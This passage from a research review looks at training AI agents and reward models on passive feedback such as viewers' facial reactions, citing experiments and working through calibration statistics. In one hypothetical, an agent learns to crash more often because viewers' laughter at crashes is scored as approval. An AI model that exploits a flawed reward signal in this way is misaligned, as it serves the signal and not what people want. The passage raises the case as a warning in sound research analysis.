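The most relevant recent test, *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), uses videos in which online creators film themselves watching something. Seven multimodal models saw a creator's reaction and four excerpts from the video the creator was watching, and had to choose the excerpt that was playing at the time. GPT-5 did best, at 50.9%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.0%. The weakest model scored 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

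Even the models that scored about 50% may not have been reading the reactions. In a further test on 109 of the items, GPT-5 chose correctly 42% of the time. It scored 38% when the researchers removed the reaction and left only the four excerpts, and 39% when they substituted another viewer's reaction. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 was probably choosing the excerpt most likely to make anyone react, although a test of this size could miss a small benefit from seeing the viewer's actual reaction.

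The models also had to explain what had caused a reaction. For example, when a dinosaur lunged at the camera and a film logo followed, six models correctly identified the lunge as the cause of a viewer's reaction, while one chose the logo. GPT-5's explanations scored 1.96 out of 5 when it was shown no reaction, 2.69 with the correct viewer's reaction and 2.75 with another viewer's. Seeing a reaction therefore improved its explanations, but the correct viewer's reaction did not help measurably more than another's.

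The models did better at judging how strong a reaction was. When they rated one moment at a time, they ordered pairs of moments the same way as a group of human raters 59% to 66% of the time, about as often as an individual human rater agreed with the others (61%). But a strong reaction can be delight or horror, so these ratings do not show whether the viewer approved.

The test was probably easier than reading passive feedback in some ways, because creators react for an audience and the researchers selected moments with strong visible or audible reactions. It was harder in other ways, because the models received no sound and only one frame per second, which can miss a brief expression. Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5.

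None of these recent tests had multimodal models judge whether an individual viewer approved of something and then compared their answers with the viewer's own opinion. The most direct estimate for mild, private reactions therefore still comes from the hidden-camera experiments, in which people and simple programs chose correctly a little under 60% of the time. A newer model could do better only if those faces contain information that the people and simple programs missed.

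## Calibrating a reader to one person

The students who guessed preferences from silent clips had no chance to learn how each face usually behaves. A household robot does have that chance. With the delay left out and noise added, the earlier model of one facial movement shows what the robot would need to learn:

reaction = personal baseline + personal slope × evaluation + noise

The baseline is the person's resting level. Noise covers everything else that moves the reading, from tracker error to a funny text message.

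Unlabelled video is enough to estimate the baseline and, roughly, the range, but not the sign of the slope.

### Subtracting the resting face

*Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection* (Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson, 2015) describes a simple way to estimate a person's resting face. The software represents each video frame as 1,606 numbers for the texture of the face and the positions of its landmarks. It takes the median of each number over the person's whole video as the estimate, then subtracts it from every frame.

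The researchers trained action-unit detectors with and without this subtraction step on three collections of spontaneous expressions. Subtraction clearly helped in 14 tests, each covering one movement in one collection, and raised their average F1 score from .33 to .46. For other movements, the effect was smaller or negative. When the researchers trained on all three collections together and tested the three movements the collections shared, the average F1 score was .49 with or without subtraction.

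The benefit of correcting for a person's resting face depends on the movement. In one collection, the score for raised outer brows rose from .34 to .59, while the score for smiles rose from .58 to .61. Baltrušaitis and colleagues conclude that software seems to need the resting face to recognize a lowered brow accurately, but can recognize smiles and raised cheeks quite well without it. The correction is therefore more useful for treating frowns as disapproval than for counting smiles.

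The median shows a resting face only if the person looks neutral most of the time. People in the third collection did not, and subtracting the median sometimes made detection worse. Someone watching an agent is more likely to look neutral, since most viewers' faces move little. The medians also came from the same videos as the test frames, so the experiment does not show whether a median from one day would work on another.

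Failing to correct for each person's baseline causes the largest errors when different people watch different behaviour. Suppose a viewer who smiles often watches a robot vacuum cleaner work in straight lines, while a viewer who rarely smiles watches it wander around the room. On a scale from 0 to 5, the raising of the lip corners averages 2.0 for the first viewer and 0.5 for the second. A reward model trained on these readings would score straight lines higher than wandering. If both viewers were equally happy with the cleaning, the whole gap is due to how much each of them usually smiles, and subtracting each viewer's own average correctly removes it.

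But the stern viewer may look stern because he liked nothing the robot did. The table compares the two explanations, assuming a slope of 0.5 for both people.

| Explanation | Resting levels (smiley, stern) | Average evaluations (smiley, stern) | Raw readings | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their faces differ | 2.0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | Straight lines look better (wrong) | The routes look equal (right) |
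| Their opinions differ | 1.25, 1.25 | +1.5, −1.5 | Straight lines look better (right) | The routes look equal (wrong) |

Both explanations produce the same average readings, because a person's average reaction is the baseline plus the slope times the average evaluation, and video shows only the total. Filming the same people watching the same routes for longer would not show which explanation is right.

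If both viewers watch both routes, the developer can compare each viewer's two averages, which cancels out the baselines. Otherwise, the developer can film people before the agent starts to get a baseline that its behaviour cannot have affected. However, people waiting for an experiment to begin may look more tense than usual.

### Rescaling by a person's range

The next correction also needs only unlabelled video. It applies the country adjustment to one person, using that person's own average and standard deviation, so people no longer score higher or lower just for differing from their compatriots. It also stops the most expressive viewers from dominating an average across viewers.

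It has a similar cost to subtraction, because a face can move little for several reasons:

variance of reactions = slope² × variance of evaluations + noise variance

If one viewer's readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's 0.05, dividing each viewer's readings by their standard deviation makes a movement of 0.1 from the second count as much as a movement of 1.0 from the first. This is right if the second viewer has strong opinions but shows them with small movements. But if she was indifferent throughout and the variation in her readings is mostly tracker error, rescaling makes random errors look like strong opinions.

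Another way to calibrate a reader is to record the person making facial movements on request. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, did this for a neckband whose two infrared cameras film the wearer's chin and cheeks from below. Each wearer spent about five minutes copying movements from a video, such as raising the eyebrows, while a phone recorded their face from the front. A neural network was trained on these paired recordings to reconstruct facial movements from the neckband's images. The wearers then watched 30 short videos, 20 of which showed a person or a robot making a mistake. A detector of reactions to mistakes worked better with the reconstructed faces than with measurements from the face-analysis software OpenFace.

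Calibration took only five minutes of copying movements, but it did not work for everyone. The researchers excluded one person for erratic head movements during calibration, and others because of badly adjusted cameras or large earrings. Copied movements also show how far a face can move, which may be much further than it moves when the person likes something.

### Adapting a whole model without labels

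Faces also differ in shape, and software can confuse shape with movement. Chu, De La Torre and Cohn (2013), in *Selective Transfer Machine for Personalized Facial Action Unit Detection*, addressed this with a method that uses labelled images of many people and unlabelled images of one new person. While training the detector, it gives more weight to the labelled images most relevant to that person. Someone with heavy brows would therefore get a detector trained mostly on similar faces.

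The method outperformed general detectors on all three databases in the first study, and on all four in *Selective Transfer Machine for Personalized Facial Expression Analysis* (2017). The researchers tested it on the same recordings it had adapted to, so these results do not show whether an adapted detector would work in a later session. A system could repeat the adaptation for each session, since adapting requires no new labels.

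Unlabelled video can also make a model worse if it contains only one kind of expression. In *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 77 people to distinguish neutral faces from faces in severe pain caused by heat. They then adapted it to ten new people using only video of their neutral faces. The table shows the average accuracy for these ten people.

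| Adaptation to the new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| Standard method SHOT, neutral video | 50.4% |
| Standard method NRC, neutral video | 60.3% |
| The researchers' method, neutral video | 80.2% |
| Labelled images of the person, neutral and in pain | 95.2% |

The two standard methods assume that the new person's video contains both neutral faces and expressions of pain. When it contains only neutral faces, the adapted model becomes biased towards classifying faces as neutral. The proposed method avoids this bias by training on artificial images that combine the new person's appearance with other people's expressions of pain.

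Accuracy rose from 48% to 72% for the person on whom the unadapted model was least accurate, but by a point or less for two people on whom it was already accurate. The method also raised accuracy from 55% to 79% in a separate test on stress, which used people's own ratings as the correct answers. In each test, the clips came from the same dataset as the neutral video, and the researchers did not test whether the gain lasted to another day.

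### Why unlabelled video cannot show what a smile means

The artificial images of pain depend on the assumption that the new person expresses pain as other people do. A similar assumption about approval would be wrong for someone who smiles when annoyed, and no amount of unlabelled video would reveal the mistake.

Suppose a viewer smiles at half of an agent's moves. She may be someone who smiles when pleased and liked those moves, or someone who smiles when annoyed and disliked them. Both cases would produce the same video, because reversing the signs of both the slope and the evaluations in the model leaves every reaction unchanged (0.5 × 1 = −0.5 × −1).

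Cui and colleagues trained one mapping from reactions to rewards for all viewers, but expected mappings trained for particular people to work better. Developers can sometimes use outside knowledge, such as the pay incentive in Robotaxi, to work out what a person's reactions mean. Outside knowledge is less useful for questions of taste, such as whether an owner enjoys a robot's jokes. The system is supposed to learn the answer from the owner, so it needs some explicit feedback.

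### Borrowing from other people

A system can ask someone to rate some moments, then calculate how their reactions changed with the ratings. With few ratings, however, the measured slope is mostly noise. Partial pooling reduces this problem by drawing a noisy personal slope towards the population average:

pooled slope = *w* × measured slope + (1 − *w*) × average slope

*w* = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + noise variance ÷ *n*)

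Here *n* is the number of rated moments, and the ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1. The weight *w* is close to 0 when the system has few ratings or the person's reactions are noisy. It approaches 1 as ratings accumulate, and faster if people differ greatly, because the average is then a poorer guide to any one person.

Suppose the average slope is 0.2, the between-person variance is 0.04, the noise variance is 1 and the person has rated 25 moments. The noise variance divided by 25 is also 0.04, so *w* is 0.5. If this person's measured slope is −0.1, the pooled slope is 0.05, halfway between −0.1 and 0.2. The system would then give very little weight to the person's smiles, which is sensible while there is so little evidence about what they mean.

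These numbers are hypothetical, but an average slope of 0.2 corresponds to a within-person correlation of about .20, similar to the weaker laboratory results for disgust. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 16% of people in this population have negative slopes. The table shows what would happen if the measured slope stayed at −0.1 as the person rated more moments.

| Rated moments | Weight *w* | Pooled slope | Probability that the true slope is negative |
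|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 67% |
| 400 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 96% |

The pooled slope becomes negative only after 50 ratings. Clearer reactions would reduce the number needed. If the noise variance were 0.25 instead of 1, 25 ratings would be as informative as 100 are in the table. Someone who laughs loudly whenever a robot annoys them is therefore much easier to calibrate to than someone who smiles faintly.

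To use partial pooling, developers also have to estimate an average and a between-person variance from people who both reacted and gave ratings. If those people all came from one country, the system's starting estimate for every new user would reflect that country's habits.

### Gains from labelled recordings

In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded 35 children with autism, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, each in one 25-minute therapy session with a Nao robot. Five trained coders rated each child's valence, arousal and engagement from the recordings. The researchers first trained a neural network on all the children, then copied parts of it into branches for each country, sex and child and adjusted these separately. As in partial pooling, each child's branch starts from what the network learned from all the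 children.

On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the coders, the shared network averaged 54 and the personalized one 59. The coders' average agreement with each other was 55. Personalization significantly improved estimates of engagement for 31 of the 35 children, but estimates of valence, which is closer to approval, for only 24. It made some children's results worse. The network also did worse on the two girls in the Japanese group, because their branch had too little data and learned accidental details.

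This five-point gain required a lot of labelling, about 15 minutes of recordings per child. The researchers used 40% of each child's data to train the model and another 20% to choose its best version. They also split the data at random within a single session, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain lasted. However, the shared network had already been trained on the same children, so personalization might add more when compared with a network that had not.

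*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) shows how much a random split of the data can overstate the accuracy of a personal model. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of 26 people who had talked to a robot that failed three times in succession. They labelled frames from before the first failure "no error" and all later frames "error". When they shuffled the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, detectors that used only facial data were right 93.5% of the time. When they trained on reactions to the first failure and tested on reactions to the second and third, accuracy fell to 74%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people.

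Even 74% may be too high, because the neutral test frames still came from the same part of the conversation as the neutral training frames. Every error frame also came later than every neutral one, so a detector could have relied partly on other changes during the conversation, such as growing tiredness.

Some recent systems use far fewer labels, though they read signals other than facial expressions. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) adapted a program that recognizes emotion in speech to 20 speakers, using 12 labelled clips from each. Results declined for only one speaker, whose clips the researchers considered poorly chosen. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026), which uses tiny eye movements, reports a gain of 2.3% from only 1% of a new user's data. But users averaged about 45 one-second samples each, so 1% is less than one sample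 per person, and the gain needs confirmation on longer recordings.

### Testing calibration on later sessions

A household robot has to learn from a user's early sessions and work in later ones. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) tested this with seven children with autism, who played mathematics games with a robot at home for a month. Coders marked when each child was engaged. The researchers compared general models, trained on other children, with individual models trained on the first part of a child's own recordings and tested on the rest.

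Early data from the same child were no better for training than data from other children. The general models reached an AUC of about .90, while individual models reached .77 when trained on the first 10% of a child's recordings and .87 when trained on the first half. The individual models also detected only 45% of the moments when a child was disengaged, compared with 61% for the general models. Models trained on a random sample of everyone's recordings detected 82%, but a robot could not use that method during the month because it would need labels from sessions that had not happened yet.

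The children's behaviour changed considerably over the month. One child was engaged 82% of the time in the first tenth of the month and 19% in the last tenth, so an individual model trained on early sessions would have had few examples of that child losing interest. The averages and spread of the measurements also differed significantly between sessions.

This is a reason not to rely on early data alone, but it is not direct evidence against calibrating facial expressions. The most useful inputs included the time elapsed, the number of people present and the child's distance from the camera. Engagement also differs from approval. Jain and colleagues compared models trained only on other children with models trained only on the individual child. Partial pooling would combine both sources of data and could do better than either.

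More recent evidence on how long the benefit of calibration lasts is limited. *Camera-based implicit mind reading by capturing higher-order semantic dynamics of human gaze* (2025) describes a system that infers emotion from where people look. Its F1 scores stayed between about .70 and .73 from day 1 to day 17. In a separate test, models personalized to ten users scored from .734 to .747, compared with .722 for a general model. These results suggest that the system was stable and that personalization helped slightly, but they don't show that the gain from personalization lasted 17 days.

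For smart glasses that sense facial movement, *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (2026) found that training first on unlabelled sensor data improved recognition for new wearers, especially when labels were scarce. It leaves open how much calibration each wearer needs and whether continual adaptation stays stable over long use. Even taking the glasses off and putting them back on can change the measurements.

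### Correcting for drift

If a person's resting level changes after calibration, every later reading will be wrong by the same amount. Subtracting a running average of recent measurements can correct for this. Cui and colleagues used this method on head position to separate nods and head shakes from the viewer's posture.

This works for nods because they are much faster than changes in posture, but approval can also change slowly. Suppose an agent's work gets steadily worse over an hour, and the reading for the user's lip corners falls steadily from 1.5 to 1.0. A baseline averaged over the previous five minutes would fall too, so the final reading would be only about 0.02 below the baseline. A baseline fixed at the start would show the full drop of 0.5, but it would show the same drop if the user were only tired.

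As with the repeated joke, explicit ratings can separate the two cases. At each rated moment, the system can rearrange the model to estimate the baseline:

baseline ≈ reaction − slope × evaluation

It can then average these estimates over recent ratings to keep the baseline up to date.

The slope can also drift, for example if people become less expressive over time, as they did slightly with the robot photographer. A system can adapt by giving old ratings less weight, but this leaves it with less evidence. In the partial-pooling example, a system that kept only the latest 25 ratings would never give the person's own data a weight above 0.5, however long they used it.

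### Reducing the number of ratings

At one rating per minute, a user would need nearly seven hours to give the 400 ratings in the table. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, notes that giving explicit feedback interrupts people's tasks, and that they give less feedback as an interaction goes on. In an earlier experiment, Candon and colleagues found that reminders from a robot led people to give feedback sooner and more often. However, reminders also interrupt people.

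According to *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026), a general model adjusted to only a few labelled samples can overfit. Its method instead builds a profile of each person from unlabelled recordings of their body signals. A similar profile of someone's face could not prove that they smile when annoyed. But if people with similar profiles tended to do so, the system could start from their average slope instead of the whole population's, and might then need fewer ratings.

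*Learning to Transfer* (Almaev et al., 2015) used labelled examples of a person's smiles (AU12) to help build detectors for that person's other facial movements, even without labels for those movements. This reduces the work of trained coders rather than users, since the labels record which muscles moved, not whether the person approved.

Users' actions can provide some of the missing information about approval. Candon gives the example of a robot that hands someone cheese for a pizza before they have added the pepperoni. The person may not consider this bad enough to press a "bad job" button, but may roll their eyes and put an ingredient aside. Candon's *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026) presents a model that learns from button presses and physical actions together. A system could use such actions as extra labels when calibrating to a user's face, although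 people also move ingredients for reasons unrelated to the robot.

Candon also proposes using people's reactions to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. Asking just after an unusual smile could quickly reveal what it meant. But a system that asked only after strong reactions would never learn how often the user disapproves with a still face, so it should also ask at random moments.

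## What weak reactions can teach a reward model

Even after calibration, many readings of a face will be wrong. A reward model can still learn from them if they are right more often than chance, because random errors largely cancel out over many readings. How many readings it needs depends on how accurate each one is and whether the errors are random.

### How many weak labels match a good one

Suppose a developer wants to know what share *p* of an agent's moves a viewer approves of. Each move gets a yes-or-no label that is correct with probability *q*. The share of moves labelled "approve" will then be

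observed share = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)

The developer can work backwards from the observed share to *p*. But when *p* rises by one point, the observed share rises by only 2*q* − 1 points, so any sampling error grows when the developer converts it back. More labels can make up for this. If the viewer approves of about half of the moves, the number of labels that match one perfect label is

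1 ÷ (2*q* − 1)²

The table also shows how much information each label carries, in bits. One bit is the information in an always-correct answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

| Accuracy of each label | Labels that match one perfect label | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 156 | 0.005 |
| 57% | 51 | 0.014 |
| 66% | 10 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.53 |

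The 57% row uses the figure from the hidden-camera experiments on mild reactions, and the 54% row uses the stricter version of the same result. Small gains matter a great deal at these low accuracies, because a reader that doubles its margin over chance needs only a quarter as many labels.

With 100 perfect labels, the developer could estimate the viewer's approval rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. At 57% accuracy, the same precision takes about 5,100 labels. If a camera picks up one usable reaction every ten seconds, collecting that many takes about 14 hours, whereas a viewer who rates one move a minute would give 100 ratings in an hour and 40 minutes. Even a rating that is right only 90% of the time provides as much information as about 33 of these reactions. Reactions therefore provide more information than ratings only if the system collects more than about 33 of them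 for every rating the viewer would have been willing to give.

These figures are for an overall approval rate. It is harder to learn whether people liked one particular move. If 51 people watched the same move and the developer took a majority vote of their 57%-accurate labels, the result would be right about 84% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 135 people.

Random errors also shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. In the standard model for paired comparisons, an output with a two-point lead has an 88% chance of being chosen. If only 57% of the labels are correct, the better output will win just 55% of the labelled comparisons, and the reward model will learn a lead of about 0.2 points. It will still rank the two outputs correctly. But if a developer mixed these comparisons with accurate ones without allowing for the difference in accuracy, the learned lead would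 fall somewhere between 0.2 and 2 points.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of each other and equally likely in both directions. Reactions often break both assumptions.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

When viewers share errors, as when they all laugh at a crash, extra viewers add little. If the errors for any two viewers have a correlation of *c*, then *n* viewers are worth only

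*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just .05, a thousand viewers are worth about 20, and a million viewers are also worth about 20.

The damage increases once an agent learns from the labels. A random error might raise the score of one crash and lower the score of the next, but if laughter counts as approval, every funny crash gets a higher score. The agent then learns to crash more often, and people laugh more. A developer who keeps retraining the reward model on new reactions could take that laughter as further evidence that people like crashes.

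Expressive people cause a different error because they contribute more reactions than others. Imagine 20 people who share an office with a talkative robot. Five are expressive and show ten readable reactions each, while the other 15 show one each. Four of the expressive people like the chatter, but only three of the quiet ones do. Although 35% of the people like it, 66% of the reactions are positive (43 of 65). Recording for twice as long would double both reaction counts, but the share would still be 66%.

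Giving each person equal weight corrects the figure in this example, where every reaction is read correctly. In practice, misread reactions would make the weighted estimate less reliable, because three-quarters of it would depend on people who each reacted only once. Weighting also cannot account for the opinions of people who never visibly react.

### Silence is not neutral

Most recorded faces show no clear reaction, so how a reward model treats still faces can matter more than how accurate the face reader is. For example, a hypothetical viewer dislikes 600 of an agent's 1,000 moves. She shows her feelings at 30% of the moves she likes and 10% of those she dislikes, as might happen if good moves amuse her and bad ones only irritate her.

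| | Liked moves | Disliked moves |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reaction | 120 | 60 |
| No visible reaction | 280 | 540 |

Discarding the still faces makes it look as if she likes 67% of the moves, when she likes 40%. Scoring still faces as zero, positive reactions as +1 and negative ones as −1 gives an average of +0.06, but her real opinions average −0.2. Both methods make the agent look good when she dislikes most of its moves, even though the program read every visible reaction correctly.

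In this example, a still face is weak evidence of dislike, because she disliked 66% of the moves that got no reaction. In someone who complains readily and enjoys things quietly, a still face would instead suggest approval. The developer cannot tell from a recording which kind of person the viewer is, but can find out by asking her a few questions. If the developer asked about 50 randomly chosen moves that got no reaction, she would say that she liked about 17 of them. Combining that share with her visible reactions gives an overall approval rate close to the true 40%, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 11 percentage points.

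### The Robotaxi experiment

The Robotaxi experiment by Cui and colleagues is the most direct early test of whether an agent can learn from passive feedback. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each drove the bus for a practice round and then chose a vehicle to lease. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make viewers care more about the result. Each person then watched three episodes alone in a room. They started with $12 in poker chips, and the researchers added or removed chips after each episode according to the bus's earnings.

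The researchers deliberately made the bus drive badly. It switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and occasionally changed its plan on the way to a target. They expected such surprises to produce more reactions.

Before training a program, six of the researchers tested whether they could read the reactions themselves. Each watched one episode from every viewer, with the passengers, roadblocks and cars disguised as coloured shapes, and tried to rank the three objects by value from the viewer's face. Their average Kendall's tau was .21, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. The best judge scored .57, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one reliably above chance. The worst scored −.18. An average of 60% is unimpressive, since each ranking drew on a whole episode of reactions. But the best judge's score suggests that the faces contained more information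 than most of the judges could use.

Two of the researchers then marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the recordings, without seeing what the bus was doing. Smiles were common but weren't linked to either good or bad events. Frowns were linked to losses and nods to gains, and they typically began about a second and a half after the event. Viewers reacted very similarly to losing one point and losing five, so it was hard to tell from their faces how bad a loss was. Across all the movements, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Viewers who reacted early could presumably see where the bus was heading.

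The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from a short stretch of facial and head movement, whether the viewer had just seen a gain of six, a loss of one or a loss of five. The network received no information about the game, so it could be tried on other tasks. To rank the objects, the program started with all six possible orders equally likely, updated their probabilities after each event, and chose the most probable order at the end of the episode.

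The program ranked the objects significantly better than chance on episodes held out of training, though its network had trained on the same viewers' other two episodes. Results varied widely between viewers. On the episodes that the human judges had watched, the program mostly did badly with viewers the judges had found difficult and well with those they had found easy, as one would expect if some people's faces carry less information.

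### Live sessions and a robot arm

Ten people who had not contributed training data each watched one live episode, while the program updated its estimates from their faces and adjusted the bus's driving to match. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than it would have by driving at random. Cui and colleagues describe this evaluation as informal. Because of the pandemic, they recruited their friends, who watched without pay and without a practice drive. The lack of pay probably made the task harder for the program, since the viewers had less reason to care about the score, but friends may react more openly than strangers.

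The task was also unusually easy because the program had only six possible orders to choose from. Two of the six put passengers first, which is enough for the bus to drive well. In seven of the ten sessions, the bus ended up favouring one of those two. A program choosing at random would do that in about a third of sessions, and would have about a 2% chance of doing it in seven or more out of ten. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it shows only that faces can help a program choose among a handful of options.

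Identifying the correct order out of six possibilities takes at most 2.6 bits of information. About 180 independent labels that are each 57% likely to be right could supply that much. Sorting 1,000 chatbot answers from best to worst takes about 8,500 bits, or 600,000 such labels. A reward model would need fewer, because what it learns about one answer also applies to similar ones, but the gap between the two tasks is still very large.

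The researchers failed to get more detailed information from the faces. They trained networks to predict, for example, whether each move was the best one available, or how much it would affect later earnings. On new data, none of these networks did better than guessing the same value every time. The researchers suspect this is because a viewer's face looks almost the same from one move to the next, while the correct label may change completely. A reward model for an agent that acts continuously would have the same problem.

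In the last test, 14 of the viewers watched a robot arm that earned them $2 for putting a can in a recycling bin and lost them $1 for putting anything else in it. The network trained on Robotaxi scored how positive each viewer's reactions were, and the researchers averaged the scores across viewers. The averages ranked eight robot movements in roughly the right order (tau = .70). This is encouraging because sorting rubbish is very different from driving a bus. But the ranking used reactions pooled across viewers, and the network had already trained on these same people.

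### Trainers who know they are teaching

A much larger experiment shows how much clearer facial expressions become when people mean to teach. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2021) asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, although only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw how their agent ranked against those of family members or friends training in the same room.

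A neural network then predicted from each visitor's face whether a key press had been positive or negative. The last column shows the results of the formula for random errors.

| Condition | Accuracy | Labels that match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% | 10 |
| Told that faces would count | 70% | 6 |
| Competing with others | 73% | 5 |
| Both | 78% | 3 |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, and the network was always tested on people it had not trained on. Together, the instruction and the competition made each facial label about three times as useful. But deliberate smiles are explicit feedback, so the last row is weak evidence about people who are just watching.

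Even the 66% is probably too high for passive feedback. Every visitor knew they were teaching, and the network used only the two seconds around each key press, so its task didn't include working out whether a reaction was about the agent or what a still face meant.

Li and colleagues also tested what an agent could learn from these readings. They replayed the recorded training sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In three of the four conditions, the agent did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where visitors had both competed and used their faces deliberately, the agent scored about 10, compared with about 20 for an agent whose positive and negative labels were all correct.

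In principle, 66% accuracy is enough with ten times as many labels. But each visitor trained for at most 15 minutes, and the replay could not produce more key presses. A home user's patience sets a similar limit. The replayed agent also had to follow the original agent's moves, so the test could not show whether its own mistakes would have drawn clearer reactions.

The strength of feedback mattered, as well as whether it was positive or negative. Scores dropped partway through training, when visitors began to teach Mario more complicated behaviour. The agent recovered if it learned from the original key presses, which counted for more when someone pressed repeatedly. It did not recover if it learned only whether each piece of feedback was positive or negative, even when those labels contained no errors. This makes it more concerning that Robotaxi viewers reacted so similarly to small and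 large losses.

### Training language models on listeners' faces

Researchers have also used facial reactions to try to improve chatbots and other generative models. Cui and colleagues cite a 2018 project by Natasha Jaques and others that used facial feedback to improve a sketch-drawing model. For language models, the most useful evidence comes from two related experiments with Llama 2, an older model from Meta.

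*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which lasted half an hour on average. After each conversation, each participant rated how positive or negative they had felt. Software classified the listener's expression during each remark, scoring a positive face as 1 and any other face as 0. A reward model learned to predict these scores from the words alone, and the researchers used it to train Llama 2. Crowd workers then compared the resulting chatbot's replies with those of other versions.

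When facial expressions were the only reward, the trained chatbot did worse than the original Llama 2 on five of eight criteria, including how interesting and how specific its replies were. It did better on the other three, including whether the replies made sense. One possible reason for the weak result is that a still face scored 0, whether the listener was absorbed in a story or found it offensive.

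A chatbot trained only on the ratings given after each conversation did worse than the original on all eight criteria. But one trained on both faces and ratings did better than those trained on either alone. It was the best version on six criteria, and crowd workers said they would talk to it again 42% of the time, compared with 28% for the original.

The combined reward model, which gives each remark its own score, had to keep two errors small:

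rating error = (conversation rating − sum of the remarks' scores)²

face error = (face score for a remark − score of that remark)²

The rating shows how well the whole conversation went, and the listener's facial expressions suggest which remarks contributed to that. Using both suits passive feedback, because the total reward has to stay close to the listener's own rating, so a listener who smiles at everything cannot raise it much. The smiles still help to show when something went well.

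*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) continued this work with the same conversations. It used OpenAI's o3-mini model, rather than a fixed formula, to divide each rating among the remarks. One version received only the transcript, and another also received written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze, nods and tone of voice. Adding these descriptions could change the scores considerably. When one speaker asked, "have you finished college?", the transcript-only version scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, while the version with descriptions scored it as clearly negative. The listener may have been uncomfortable with the question, but no one checked this with them.

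The table shows how often crowd workers said that a chatbot's replies met each criterion.

| Training | Positivity | Interest | Would talk to again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| Faces only | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| Rating, divided using the transcript | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Rating, divided using transcript and reactions | 23% | 22% | 21% |

The faces-only version scored below the original on all nine criteria in this test. In a separate test on emotional-support conversations, it scored above the original on eight of nine, though most of those differences were not statistically significant. This inconsistency suggests that facial expressions alone are an unreliable reward.

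Most of the improvement over the original came from dividing the rating sensibly, which o3-mini could largely do from the words. Adding reactions helped on seven of the nine criteria and hurt on two, by less than four points each time. The reactions seemed more useful on a set of computer-written dialogues, where the version with reactions beat the original significantly on six criteria and the transcript-only version did so on none.

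Both experiments trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The listeners were also reacting to another person on a video call and probably smiled partly out of politeness. People reading a chatbot's answers by themselves may give a system much less to learn from.

### Weighing a reaction against a rating

A system that receives both smiles and ratings has to decide how much each should count. For independent yes-or-no evidence, Bayes' rule gives the weight:

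weight = ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))

A reaction such as a smile that is right 57% of the time gets a weight of 0.28, and a rating that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so it takes about eight smiles to cancel one bad rating. If the developer wrongly assumes that smiles are right 75% of the time, each gets a weight of 1.10, and two smiles cancel the rating. Overestimating the accuracy of facial reactions can therefore make a system worse than one that ignores them.

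Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, built this kind of weighting into a robot that passes ingredients to someone making a pizza. The passive evidence is the person's own actions, not their face. When the person adds an ingredient, the robot treats that choice as probably better than the other actions available at the time. When the person presses a button to approve or reject the robot's action, the robot makes a similar comparison among its own options. For a choice between two actions, the assumed probability that the feedback favours the better one is

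1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*b* × difference in value</sup>)

The robot has a separate value of *b* for each kind of feedback. If one action is better than another by one point, feedback with a *b* of 0.1 favours the better action 52% of the time, compared with 73% for a *b* of 1 and practically always for a *b* of 10. In simulations, combining actions with button presses improved the robot's estimates of what people wanted, and the researchers saw a similar trend with real users.

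The same method could include facial reactions, with a low *b*. Ideally *b* would differ from person to person, because a single value would give too much influence to the smiles of people who smile at everything. Partial pooling can estimate each person's *b* from a few ratings.

Giving each reaction a small weight does not protect against errors that many reactions share. Each smile at a comic crash may count for only 0.28, but 100 of them would add up to 28, which would outweigh a dozen ratings. A developer can limit this by capping the total influence of reactions to the same kind of event, or by letting ratings set the overall level, as Lee and colleagues did.

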